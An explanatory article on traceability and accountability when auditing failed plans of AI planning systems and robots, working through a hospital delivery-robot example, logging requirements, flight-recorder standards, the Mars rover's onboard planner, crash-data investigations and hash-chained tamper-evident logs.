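# Auditing a failed plan: traceability and accountability in AI planning systems

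## Planners, learned controllers and what an audit of a failed plan asks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, searches for a sequence of actions that a machine can carry out to get from a given situation to a goal. The planner uses an explicit model, which is a written description of the possible facts and actions. Engineers use planners to direct machines such as underwater inspection vehicles and indoor robots that fetch and carry.

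The auditor of a failed plan works from the record, meaning everything the system logged about the run, and tries to establish which step went wrong and who is accountable for it. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues point out that deploying planners creates a need for an audit trail that covers both the actions and the planner's decisions about their order.

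### The planning task

The standard way of writing down a planning task goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots that push boxes and drive through doorways. In describing the program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, were mainly concerned with how to handle the facts that an action doesn't change. An earlier system needed a separate logical statement to establish that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes instead listed the facts that each action changes and assumed that all the others still hold.

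The modern version, as Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) set it out in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, has four parts, written ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false. A state is the subset of F that is true at one moment, and any fact missing from it counts as false. I is the initial state and G is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end. A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), add effects add(*a*), delete effects del(*a*) and a cost c(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* when *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and it then leads to the state

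γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In words: strike out the delete effects, write in the add effects, leave the rest. This change from one state to the next is a transition. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is applicable in the state that its predecessors left behind, and whose last state contains G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan of minimal cost is optimal. (Pozanco and colleagues also allow preconditions that require a fact to be false.)

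F and A together make up the domain model. Most planners read it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which keeps the domain model in one file and the initial state and goal of a particular job in another. An auditor can therefore find the standing assumptions about a hospital, for example, in the first file and the facts of a particular delivery in the second.

In this example, a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The initial state has two facts: the robot is at the pharmacy, and the door between the corridor and the ward is open. The goal is that the medicine is delivered. The robot has five actions.

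| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up medicine | robot at pharmacy | robot has medicine | nothing | 1 |
| Move to corridor | robot at pharmacy | robot in corridor | robot at pharmacy | 2 |
| Go through door | robot in corridor; door open | robot in ward | robot in corridor | 2 |
| Take detour | robot in corridor | robot in ward | robot in corridor | 5 |
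| Deliver | robot in ward; robot has medicine | medicine delivered | robot has medicine | 1 |

Two plans reach the goal without wasted steps. Both begin with the pick-up and the move to the corridor, and end with the delivery. The plan through the door totals 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the detour totals 1 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the planner chooses the door.

Every state along the chosen plan contains "door open", because no action deletes it and the STRIPS convention carries it forward. By the time the robot reaches the door, that fact is two transitions old, and no step of the plan has checked it. The choice of plan depends on this fact, because without "door open" in the initial state, the detour would be the only route left.

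In this crude model, the pharmacy never runs out of medicine and the robot cannot open a door. Research systems use more detailed models. *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a planner for large indoor spaces whose model includes doors that can be open or closed, an action for opening them, and travel costs that the software computes from a map. But the crude model is enough to produce a failure worth auditing. The robot picks up the medicine, moves to the corridor and stops there at step 3, so the ward gets no medicine.

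### From plan to movement

A plan has no effect until other software carries it out. Nilsson and Fikes already separated the operator, a description that the planner searches over, from the routine that makes the robot act. The software that runs these routines, called the executive, sends the commands and watches their results. Another component, state estimation, turns sensor readings into the facts that the planner takes as input. These parts work at different levels of detail. In their survey of such systems, *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, Wertheim and Brafman (2025) describe a planner that uses a location called "kitchen" while the navigation software needs coordinates, so somebody has to write a translation between the two, which can contain errors.

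The planner therefore gets an estimate of the world. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on combining planning with learned robot skills, warns about the rule that missing facts count as false. The rule is convenient for search, but a robot that fails to detect a book has no evidence that the book is absent. For the delivery robot, the two possible errors about the door have quite different consequences. If the door sensor sends no reading, "door open" never enters the initial state and the robot takes the detour unnecessarily, which adds 3 units of cost. If the sensor's reading is out of date and shows the door as open, the robot drives up to a shut door.

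Some facts in the believed state do not come from a sensor. ROSPlan, an influential framework that connects planners to robot software, has a standard action interface that writes an action's modelled effects into the stored state. According to Wertheim and Brafman, a developer who wants to leave those effects out when an action fails has to write the interface from scratch. Another system in their survey, the CLIPS Executive, lets the developer mark a fact as sensed, and a sensing action then follows every skill that changes it. The difference matters to an auditor because "Robot has medicine" might mean that a sensor registered the package or only that the pick-up routine ended. Quartey similarly notes that a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot holds anything, and that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed.

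Since models and estimates are both imperfect, most systems replan. After an action the system updates its state, and if the observation is unexpected, the planner starts again from the updated state. Suppose the delivery robot registers a shut door. The new task starts in the corridor, without "door open", and its lowest-cost plan is the detour and the delivery, at a cost of 5 + 1 = 6. Replanning lets a system keep a simple model in an unpredictable world. However, Wertheim and Brafman note that such a planner never accounts for uncertainty in advance and has no reason to check the door before committing to a route through it. Plan repair, which alters the old plan and keeps what still works, takes less computation. According to *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024), the choice between them depends on what the planner hands over, because an executive that receives a list of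 actions without annotations can only replan when things go wrong.

When a system replans, an auditor also has to establish which plan was in force at the moment in question. Gavriilidis and colleagues work through an underwater inspection mission that needs four successive plans. The vehicle first loses its position and later springs a leak. When the leak occurs, the system removes the fact that the hardware is stable, and the next plan sends the vehicle to the surface for repair before it goes on to turn a valve.

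### Controllers without a plan

A learned controller, which researchers also call a policy, works without a plan. It is a system, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions by a rule fitted to data. In the method Quartey describes, an expert demonstrates the task, and the demonstrations pair what the robot observed with what it did. Training on these pairs produces a network that outputs actions for new observations. The network then runs in a loop, taking a new observation each time.

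In the hospital, such a controller would repeatedly take in camera images and a request and output the next movement. It might well learn to turn towards the detour when the door is shut, but an auditor would find no fact called "door open" in it and no comparison of 6 with 9. If the robot stopped in the corridor, the record would contain the images and the commands, but the calculation linking them would be very large and unlabelled. Quartey adds that small errors can carry a policy into situations its demonstrations barely cover, and that a policy may use information about a task's progress internally without exposing it in a form another component can read.

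*WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark built on failures of robot policies, has annotation rules that separate failures of task planning, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside, from failures to carry out a sensible step. A third label covers runs in which, for example, something hides the decisive moment from the camera. All the labels describe observable behaviour and, according to the rules, do not establish causes inside the policy.

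Wertheim and Brafman hold that language models and reinforcement learning do not come close to model-based systems in transparency, explainability and controllability. They advocate model-based systems, but it is hard to disagree with them here, because an auditor can check a written precondition but usually not a network weight. Using an explicit model also doesn't have to reduce performance. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, compared a small model, limited to the actions applicable under a written domain model, with a model nearly seven times its size that acted directly from images. The small model's success rate was 32.0 percentage points higher on one simulated household benchmark and 63.4 points higher on another. However, the tasks used discrete, named actions, so the comparison doesn't cover the fine control of wheels and grippers, where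 learning is most useful.

In practice the two kinds of system mix. A planner can choose the steps while a neural network performs each one, so "go through door" is both a step in a readable plan and the network that carries it out. In a dissertation, Quartey trains skills that output predicted facts alongside their movements, which gives the planner predictions to check. Quartey makes clear that these predictions do not independently measure whether the action worked.

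### Where the fault can lie

The fault behind a failed plan can lie in the planning task itself: the goal G, the domain model (F and A) or the initial state I can be wrong. Pozanco and colleagues sort hypothetical changes to a planning task in a similar way. The fault can also lie outside the task, in the instruction that gave rise to it, the search, the executive, or the physical machine and its surroundings.

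| Place | What it could look like in the delivery |
|---|---|
| Human instruction | A member of staff asked for the wrong ward, or told the robot to stop |
| Goal | The software turned a request for one ward into a goal for another, locked at that hour |
| Domain model | The model lacks the rule that this door needs a badge |
| Believed state | The initial state contained "door open" when the door was shut |
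| Search | The planner used an action where the model forbids it, or missed a cheaper plan |
| Executive | It sent the wrong command, or never asked for a new plan |
| Hardware or outside world | A wheel motor failed, or someone shut the door after the robot set off |

A fault in the goal is easy to confuse with a fault in the instruction, because software now often writes the goal. In *UniPlan*, a vision-language model, which reads images and text together, produces the goal condition from the user's instruction. The model also supplies the facts about objects, while the robot's position comes from its onboard perception and the travel costs come from the map. An error from each of these sources calls for a different repair.

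Figures on how often each kind of fault causes a failure are scarce, but *UniDomain* (2025), which describes a system that learns its domain model from robot demonstrations, breaks down the system's failures in online planning. Mislocated or misidentified objects, and hence a wrong initial state, accounted for 53.4 per cent, missing actions or facts in the model for 33.3 per cent, and misread goals for 13.3 per cent. Albinhassan and colleagues likewise traced their remaining failures to the acquisition of the state. Both results are a reason to check the believed state early. However, they come from research systems that rely on vision-language models to read a scene, and we can infer little from them about a hospital robot with worn wheels and people walking in front of it.

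The *UniDomain* breakdown does not include the search, but an auditor cannot assume that the search was sound. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees that an optimal planner gives: its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. An auditor comparing two candidate plans can confirm by hand that 6 is less than 9, but with millions of candidates the auditor needs a certificate, a proof of the planner's result that a separate program can check.

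One symptom can have many causes. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), a failure to detect an object may mean that the object is missing or that something is blocking it. The paper also separates external causes from internal ones, such as failed hardware or software modules, which leave no visible sign in the surroundings. Someone who checks the corridor will notice a shut door but not a crashed process. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a failure rate alone does not show whether to improve the model or its connection to the particular robot.

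A single stop can involve faults in several of these places. When the robot stops at a shut door, it can be true that somebody shut the door, that the believed state was out of date, that the domain model had no way for a door to close, and that the executive sent the robot forward without checking. Which of these counts as *the* fault depends on what each part was supposed to do, and no log contains that unless someone wrote it down beforehand.

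### What the audit asks

A system can have traceability, explanation or accountability without the other two. Traceability is a property of the system and its record that lets an auditor follow each action back to the inputs and decisions that produced it. An explanation answers somebody's question, often a contrastive one, such as why the robot went for the door instead of taking the detour. Accountability is a relation between people or institutions in which an identified person or organisation must explain conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Theories differ on what this relation requires, but under this definition the robot cannot be the accountable party.

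A learned controller with a complete log is traceable, but its behaviour may still be unexplained. A system can also explain an action without giving the records needed to check the explanation. The software of Gavriilidis and colleagues tells an operator in plain English that the vehicle cancelled an action because of a water leak, but leaves out the low-level algorithms that detected the leak to avoid overloading the operator with detail. That is sensible for an operator, but an auditor who had only those sentences could not check whether there was a leak. A hospital may have to answer to a regulator for late medicine even when nobody can explain why the robot stopped.

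Auditing the stopped robot means answering four questions: what happened, where events diverged from the plan, why the planner chose this plan, and who is accountable for the fault.

What happened is a matter of commands and observations in order of time. The robot picked up the medicine, moved, and stopped.

The divergence is the first step at which the observed state differs from the state the plan predicted. The plan put the robot in the ward after step 3, but the robot was in the corridor. The mismatch may have begun earlier. If the record shows that the door was already shut while the robot was at the pharmacy, the actual state differed from the predicted one before the first move, and the difference only became visible in the corridor. Plan validation, a mechanical check that every action is applicable under the domain model and that the plan reaches the goal, helps distinguish a bad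 plan from a good one that was carried out in conditions it wasn't made for.

The planner chose the door because, given "door open", 6 is less than 9. The choice was correct on its inputs, and a planner's choice can be correct only in that sense. Quartey makes the general point that a plan is correct relative to its specification, its action model and the link between its symbols and real things.

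Establishing what happened does not settle who is accountable. Even if the record proves that the door was shut and that the executive never checked it, someone still has to decide whether that check was the duty of the robot's manufacturer, its installer or the hospital.

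## What to record so that a planner's decision can be rebuilt

The audit of the stopped delivery robot is limited by what the system recorded. Staff can describe the corridor afterwards, but the information the planner used existed only in the computer's memory until later updates replaced it. The system therefore has to save that information at the time of planning, along with what the robot did next.

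### The minimum record

The minimum has eleven fields, and each helps to answer at least one of the audit's four questions.

| Field | What to write down | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact domain model the planner loaded, and who released it | Why this plan; who is accountable |
| Believed state | Every fact in the initial state, with its source and age | Why this plan; where events diverged |
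| Goal | The goal as the planner received it | Why this plan |
| Planner build and settings | Software version, search method, options | Why this plan |
| Random seed | The number that starts any random choices | Why this plan |
| Time limit | The limit, and whether the search finished within it | Why this plan |
| Plan produced | The actions in order, with their total cost | Where events diverged; why this plan |
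| Commands and results | Each command with its time, and how it ended | What happened |
| Observed state | The facts after each step, with source and age | What happened; where events diverged |
| Replanning triggers | The rules in force, and each event that set one off | What happened; who is accountable |
| Human inputs | Requests, stops and overrides, and who gave them | What happened; who is accountable |

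The first six fields hold everything that can change the planner's output. Some planners choose at random between options that look equally good, and reusing the same seed makes them repeat those choices. A planner that reaches its time limit may return the best plan it has found so far, so the same inputs can lead to a different plan on a slower or busier computer.

A planner does not need the source and age of a fact, so a developer who logs only what the planner received will lose both. An auditor then cannot tell a door that a sensor had just checked from one that was open earlier in the day. The plan itself should also be saved, because anyone with the first six fields can compute it again, but nobody can tell whether the result is the same without the original to compare.

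For the failed delivery, the system writes the following entries before the robot moves.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Human input | 14:01:50, ward nurse requests medicine |
| Goal | Medicine delivered |
| Model version | Version 12, released by the installer |
| Believed state | Robot at pharmacy (position tracking, 1 second old); door open (door sensor, reading of 13:51:00) |
| Planner build and settings | Build 3.4, search for the cheapest plan |
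| Random seed | 7 |
| Time limit | 10 seconds; search finished |
| Plan produced, 14:02:00 | Pick up medicine, move to corridor, go through door, deliver; cost 6 |
| Replanning rule | New plan when a command returns "failed" (manufacturer's default) |

The executive adds the rest as the run goes on.

| Command sent | Result | Observed state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:01, pick up medicine | 14:02:30, succeeded | Robot at pharmacy; robot has medicine (tray scale); door open (reading of 13:51:00) |
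| 14:02:31, move to corridor | 14:03:40, succeeded | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door open (reading of 13:51:00) |
| 14:03:41, go through door | 14:04:41, timed out | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door shut (laser scanner) |
| No further commands | Replanning triggers: none. Human inputs: none | |

The reading behind "door open" was eleven minutes old when the planner used it and almost thirteen when the executive sent the robot through the door. The table also shows that the robot stood still instead of taking the detour because its last command timed out, and the replanning rule covers only commands that fail. Without a record of that rule, an auditor would see that no new plan followed but would not know why.

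### The ethical black box

Much of this record has nothing to do with planning, and roboticists have drafted a standard for that part. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and argued that investigators need one to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the draft standard, which covers robots that interact directly with people.

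The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which gives an accountability inquiry a starting point. The operating records can hold both the target position the software set for each motor and the position the motor reached. They can also hold sensor values, camera images and users' commands. The suggested default is to log motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, images every 10 seconds, and commands as they occur. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Once the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

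Every record has a date and time, but the times can be wrong. In the sample log printed with the draft, a "Run" command has a time almost 11 seconds earlier than the record before it. This is presumably a copying error, and readers can detect it only from the order of the records.

The draft leaves out too much for a planner. It has an optional field for a decision code and a reason, and the sample entry records a left turn with the reason "obstacle detected". It has no dedicated field for the goal, the plan or the version of the domain model, and even the robot's version number is optional. Manufacturers could put all of this in the fields the draft leaves them to define, but then investigators would have to learn each manufacturer's format.

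RoboTIPS, the British project behind the draft, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers for investigators who did not know what had happened. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which a volunteer played an injured resident of an assisted-living home. Pepper, a humanoid robot, wandered around the room and was supposed to call for help if the resident stopped moving. Two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident from the robot itself, the scene, the log and the sometimes unreliable testimony of five people. According to RoboTIPS (2025), investigators succeeded again in the full exercise in July 2022, and in June 2023 others found out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in a scenario that involved a software virus.

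The best-documented exercise, held in February 2024, simulated an accident with a powered exoskeleton for the arms. In the scenario, the wearer and a co-worker get into a scuffle and the co-worker falls. The wearer then carries on lifting boxes alone until one drops on his face. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, logged twelve values once a second. Six covered the wearer's muscle sensors and the resulting decisions to drive the elbow motors, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

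The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that the wearer might not have pushed his colleague. The investigators had little confidence in this finding because a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data. They were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero when the wearer fell. The organisers had in fact cut the power.

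A log full of zeros could come from a power loss or equally from a broken recorder. For this reason, Winfield and colleagues recommended after the debriefing that the robot log a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that it is powered up and working. That recommendation is a better guide than their claim that the zeros are unambiguous evidence of the power loss. The delivery robot's record likewise has an explicit "none" for replanning triggers and human inputs, because an empty field could mean that nothing happened or that nothing was logged.

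The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to understand and wanted software that could plot it or play it back. They also thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, but saw a risk in this because a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened.

An advantage of these exercises over real accidents is that the organisers know the right answer, but they also designed the recorder and chose the accidents. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour and the exoskeleton has no planner, so the results support logging commands and sensor readings but don't show whether investigators could rebuild a choice between two plans.

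### Saving the search or running it again

To rebuild that choice, an auditor needs to know what the planner considered and rejected. The planner can log its whole search, including every state it examined and every option it dropped. The delivery task has only seven reachable states, so its search would fit on a page, but realistic tasks can have millions.

Even much smaller records add up to a lot of data. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a framework that logs a robot's decisions and the alternatives it considered, at an estimated 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision. At ten decisions a second, one robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Logging also takes time, so a planner with a time limit may search less and return a different plan.

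The other way is to save only the inputs and run the search again when needed. The log stays small, and engineers can record the second run in as much detail as they like. But a trace of the second run is good evidence about the first only if the software behaves the same way both times. The two runs can differ even with identical inputs, for instance when parallel processes finish in a different order.

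NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars uses the second method. Since October 2023, a program called the Onboard Planner has decided when the rover carries out its activities, heats its motors and instruments, and sleeps. Operators used to send a fixed sequence of commands with generous time margins. They now send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and dependencies, and the planner fits them into a schedule. It has less freedom than the delivery robot's planner because people choose the activities, but people can still ask why it did one thing and left out another.

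*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes the planner's algorithm as greedy. The planner takes activities in order of priority and places each one at the first time it finds that satisfies the dependencies and the limits on resources such as power. It does not look ahead, and it does not backtrack by undoing an earlier placement to make room for a later activity. It may therefore miss the best schedule, but it saves computing time on a 133 MHz processor that also serves about 90 other tasks. The method also suits an auditor, because each placement depends only on the inputs and the placements before it.

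The planner makes a new schedule when a plan becomes active, when the rover wakes, when a timer runs out, or when an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), a set of slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, reports between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles per Martian day, with a mean of about 16. In each cycle, the planner goes through many versions of the schedule. The team had to weigh how much of this process engineers could see against how much data the rover would have to send to Earth.

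The rover sends a file called PlanSummary, which contains a snapshot of the whole schedule, the status of every activity, and the initial and final conditions. On Earth, a diagnostic tool called test_gen reruns the scheduling code from the in-flight initial conditions. It produces a full trace of the scheduling steps and reconstructs the planner's timelines, which project energy, peak power, claims on equipment and other resources over the schedule.

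The timelines matter because the planner starts with the times at which the operators permit an activity and removes those that a timeline or a dependency excludes (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). If an observation is missing from the schedule, engineers with the reconstructed timelines should be able to see what removed its last possible start time. Gaines gives an average of 6 seconds per cycle, so repeating an average Martian day's scheduling would take about a minute and a half, even at the speed of the rover's computer.

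One of the ground tests that Parjan and Gaines describe shows why the recorded inputs have to be complete. Activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. When the tester made A fail, C disappeared from the schedule. Activity D could still run because it required only that C had either finished or not been scheduled, and E could run because it had the same kind of condition on D. Someone comparing the schedules before and after would see that C was gone but would need A's status to know why.

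In the other test, activity B could run if A succeeded or if an activity called X was not on the schedule. There was no X, but the flight software treats any condition on an unknown activity as false, so X's absence did not allow B to run. An auditor with only the plan file would wrongly conclude that B could run, and therefore needs the same build of the planner. The software also checks the last two active plans for X before treating it as unknown, so the auditor needs those plans too.

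Rerunning the scheduling code does not recover everything the rover did, because the rover's executive, called the plan controller, can start an activity early if the rover is idle or delay one if, for example, a motor is still too cold. To reconstruct these changes, engineers need a log of when each activity actually started and what the rover measured at the time.

Reich and Chien report that the planner had carried out 257 plans over 429 Martian days by 29 January 2025, with 6,917 scheduling cycles. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) gives totals of over 400 plans and over 700 Martian days by December 2025. The average was still 16 revisions a day, which implies more than 11,000 schedules. Failures have been rare. Gaines counts five incident reports involving flaws in the planner's software during its first year, and the rover lost an activity in two of them.

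### Saving the reasons with the plan

A planner can also save its reasons, called the plan rationale, as it builds the plan. In *Rationale in Planning*, Polyak and Tate sort these reasons into causality, dependencies and decisions. Tate's early contribution, goal structure, lists each condition in a plan with the step that needs it and the step that makes it true.

| Condition | Needed by | Made true by |
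|---|---|---|
| Robot at pharmacy | Pick up medicine; move to corridor | Initial state |
| Robot in corridor | Go through door | Move to corridor |
| Door open | Go through door | Initial state |
| Robot in ward | Deliver | Go through door |
| Robot has medicine | Deliver | Pick up medicine |
| Medicine delivered | Goal | Deliver |

After the first two steps, "door open" is the only condition the plan needs that none of the robot's actions brings about. An execution program could use this table to identify which fact to check before the third step. Polyak and Tate cite one that used such information to detect when a condition had stopped holding and to repair minor problems without going back to the planner.

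The table shows why each action is in the plan but not why the planner preferred the door to the detour. To explain that preference, the planner has to record its decisions. Polyak and Tate describe an early method by Hayes, who kept a graph of the planner's decisions alongside the plan and linked each decision to the steps that followed from it. In Hayes's example, a robot has to push two boxes together in a four-room building. If it finds a door locked, the program traces the blocked step back to the decision that introduced it, discards the steps and decisions that depended on that decision, and keeps the rest. Hayes wanted to save work in replanning, but an auditor could use the same links to trace a failed step to the decision behind it. For the delivery robot, the entry would be "reach ward from corridor: door at 2, detour at 5, door chosen".

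Neither kind of entry shows where the planner got a fact in the initial state. In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) extended the planner SHOP3 to record this information. SHOP3 breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches actions a machine can perform. While it plans, the extended version links each precondition to the action that established it or to the information source that supplied it, such as a map or a sensor. It also links each decision to the part of the domain model that justifies it. These links record the plan's provenance, or where each part came from.

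The software can then work out how much a plan depends on a source. For each action or goal *m*, it computes E(*m*), a collection of sets of assumptions, each of which is enough to support *m*. To test a group of sources N, it keeps only the sets that contain nothing from N:

E(*m*)/N = {S ∈ E(*m*) : N ∩ S = ∅}.

If no sets remain, the plan cannot achieve *m* without at least one member of N. Friedman and colleagues demonstrate this on a plan in which an aircraft and a ground vehicle both photograph the same target. The ground vehicle's part relies on a terrain map that the analyst has little confidence in. Removing the map undermines that part, but the plan can still reach its goal through the aircraft.

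For the delivery plan, E(medicine delivered) contains one set, made up of the position tracking and the door sensor. No set remains once the door sensor is removed, so the plan depended entirely on that sensor. The delivery itself may not have, because the detour doesn't need an open door. The detour doesn't appear among the links because it was never part of the plan, so the auditor has to run the planner again without "door open" to find it.

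SHOP3's tracing also has gaps. Friedman and colleagues do not trace the domain model back to the people who wrote it, although they expect this to be fairly simple where developers keep the model under version control. Tracing a fact to its source depends on the software that assembles the initial state. If that software doesn't record that "door open" came from the door sensor, an auditor can trace the fact only as far as "initial state".

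### Measuring traceability

Temel tries to measure how complete such chains are. The framework, called TRACE, saves a record of each decision with the objects the robot detected, its beliefs about them, the chosen action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. Temel defines the evidence traceability of a decision *d* as

ET(*d*) = (factors in *d* with a documented chain to a sensor reading) / (all factors in *d*).

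Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse, where a robot made 500 decisions across five scenarios, including one with a forklift on a collision course. Evidence traceability averaged 98.6 per cent. Traceability was lost when the software corrupted links between objects and sensor data, failed to write some steps of the causal chain, or left references empty because of timing problems.

However, Temel chose how often most of these faults would occur. The simulation corrupted evidence links with a probability of 3 per cent per object and lost steps of the causal chain with a probability of 2 per cent. The 98.6 per cent therefore mainly reflects these settings, and a physical robot could do much better or worse. Temel also compares TRACE with methods that estimate which inputs most influenced a neural network's output. Temel did not run two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, but estimated from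 their design that they would score between 25 and 35 per cent.

Some of Temel's other results are inconsistent. Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and reports that 98.1 per cent of decisions met this standard. But Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. The lower figure is more plausible, because the simulation cut off the reason in 2 per cent of cases and failed to generate the alternatives' conditions in 2.5 per cent, which together would affect about 22 decisions. Temel also reports that the audit trail was 99.0 per cent complete, but the figures for the five scenarios average 99.8 per cent.

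A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't account for the quality of the evidence. The delivery robot chose the door because of two facts, its own position and "door open", and the record links both to sensor readings. Its decision would score 100 per cent, even though one reading was eleven minutes old and the door turned out to be shut. If the auditor also counted the costs of 2 and 5 as factors, the score would fall because these come from the domain model, not a sensor, but the record would be just as useful. Temel acknowledges that the measures do not show whether investigators would find the logs useful, and plans to test this with incident investigators.

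## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and open to investigators

Even if a system logs the whole minimum record, the auditor may still end up with poor evidence. Weeks or months may pass before anyone asks for the log, and until then a company with an interest in the outcome usually holds it.

### How a record loses its value

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly, and in the delivery example a wrong clock would change the result of the audit. The sensor's clock gave the time of the door reading, 13:51:00, and the robot's clock gave the time of the plan, 14:02:00. If the sensor's clock was eleven minutes slow, the reading was fresh, the door really was open, and somebody shut it in the 101 seconds before the robot tried to go through. The fault would then lie in the outside world instead of the believed state. An auditor can rule this out if the system regularly compared its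 clocks with a common source and logged the differences. Nobody can make that comparison afterwards if a technician has reset the sensor.

Recorders also have limited space, and many overwrite their oldest entries when they fill up. A robot that goes straight back to work may therefore erase the record of the failed delivery before the ward complains. A simple remedy is to copy the last few minutes to protected storage whenever a command fails or times out. The designer must decide how many minutes to keep, and car makers have sometimes kept very little.

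*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how this affects an investigation. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars were using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. One car hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 74.7 mph, and the other hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. Three people died. According to the data, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact in either crash.

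In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved no data or forward-camera images from the crash. Ford suggested that the module might have lost electrical power. However, police photographs and body-camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the recording failed. A separate stream of BlueCruise data sent from the car to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

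In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last 2 seconds before a crash. At that speed, a car travels about 65 metres in 2 seconds. Another car just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the recording was too short for investigators to assess how that car had moved relative to the Ford. The other car's movement matters for the audit because a car that swerves at the last moment can leave the one behind very little time to detect an obstacle.

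Numbering log messages consecutively helps auditors spot smaller gaps. If message 41 is followed by message 43, an auditor at least knows that one is missing. The numbers don't help when the recorder stops altogether, so the investigators of the simulated exoskeleton accident wanted a regular heartbeat entry.

Even a complete recording may be in a format that only the manufacturer can read. The NTSB needed Ford's help to access the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. Without that help, according to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. Ford cooperated, but investigators in such cases depend on the company under investigation to provide and decode the data. The hospital would have the same problem if the robot's installer held the log and the only program that opens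 it.

### Detecting later changes

Suppose the installer, worried about the eleven-minute-old reading, opens the log a week later and changes 13:51:00 to 14:01:00. The reading now looks one minute old, and nothing in the edited line shows that it was changed. Hash chaining can make such edits visible. The recorder calculates a short number, called a hash, from each entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

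A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. It computes each entry's hash by adding up the entry's digits, adding 7 times the previous hash, and keeping the last two digits of the result. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Sum of digits | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00, plan through door, using door reading of 13:51:00 | 17 | 7 × 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
| 14:03:41, command: go through door | 13 | 7 × 17 + 13 = 132 | 32 |
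| 14:04:41, result: timed out | 14 | 7 × 32 + 14 = 238 | 38 |

After the installer's edit, the digits of the first entry add up to 13 instead of 17. An auditor who recalculates the hashes from the edited log gets 13 for the first entry, 04 for the second (7 × 13 + 13 = 104) and 42 for the third (7 × 4 + 14 = 42). The log has 17, 32 and 38, so the auditor knows that somebody changed the first entry or its hash.

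The toy hash is easy to cheat, because it ignores words and has only a hundred possible values. The installer could alter another digit to bring the sum back to 17. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, and calculate

H*ᵢ* = SHA-256(H*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the new entry and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that produces the same output.

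The installer can still get round this by recalculating the whole chain and replacing the old hashes with 13, 04 and 42, which makes the edited log consistent. To make such a change detectable, the recorder creates a signed checkpoint. At 14:05:00, say, it writes a short statement that the log has three entries and that the last hash is 38, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the recorder should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The recorder then sends the checkpoint to somebody outside the installer's control, such as the hospital or an independent archive. If the auditor later receives a log that ends in 42, it won't match the 38 in the checkpoint.

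The checkpoint records the number of entries, here three, to reveal deletions at the end of the chain. If the installer removes the third entry, the remaining two still have valid hashes, 17 and 32, so checking the chain alone would not reveal the deletion.

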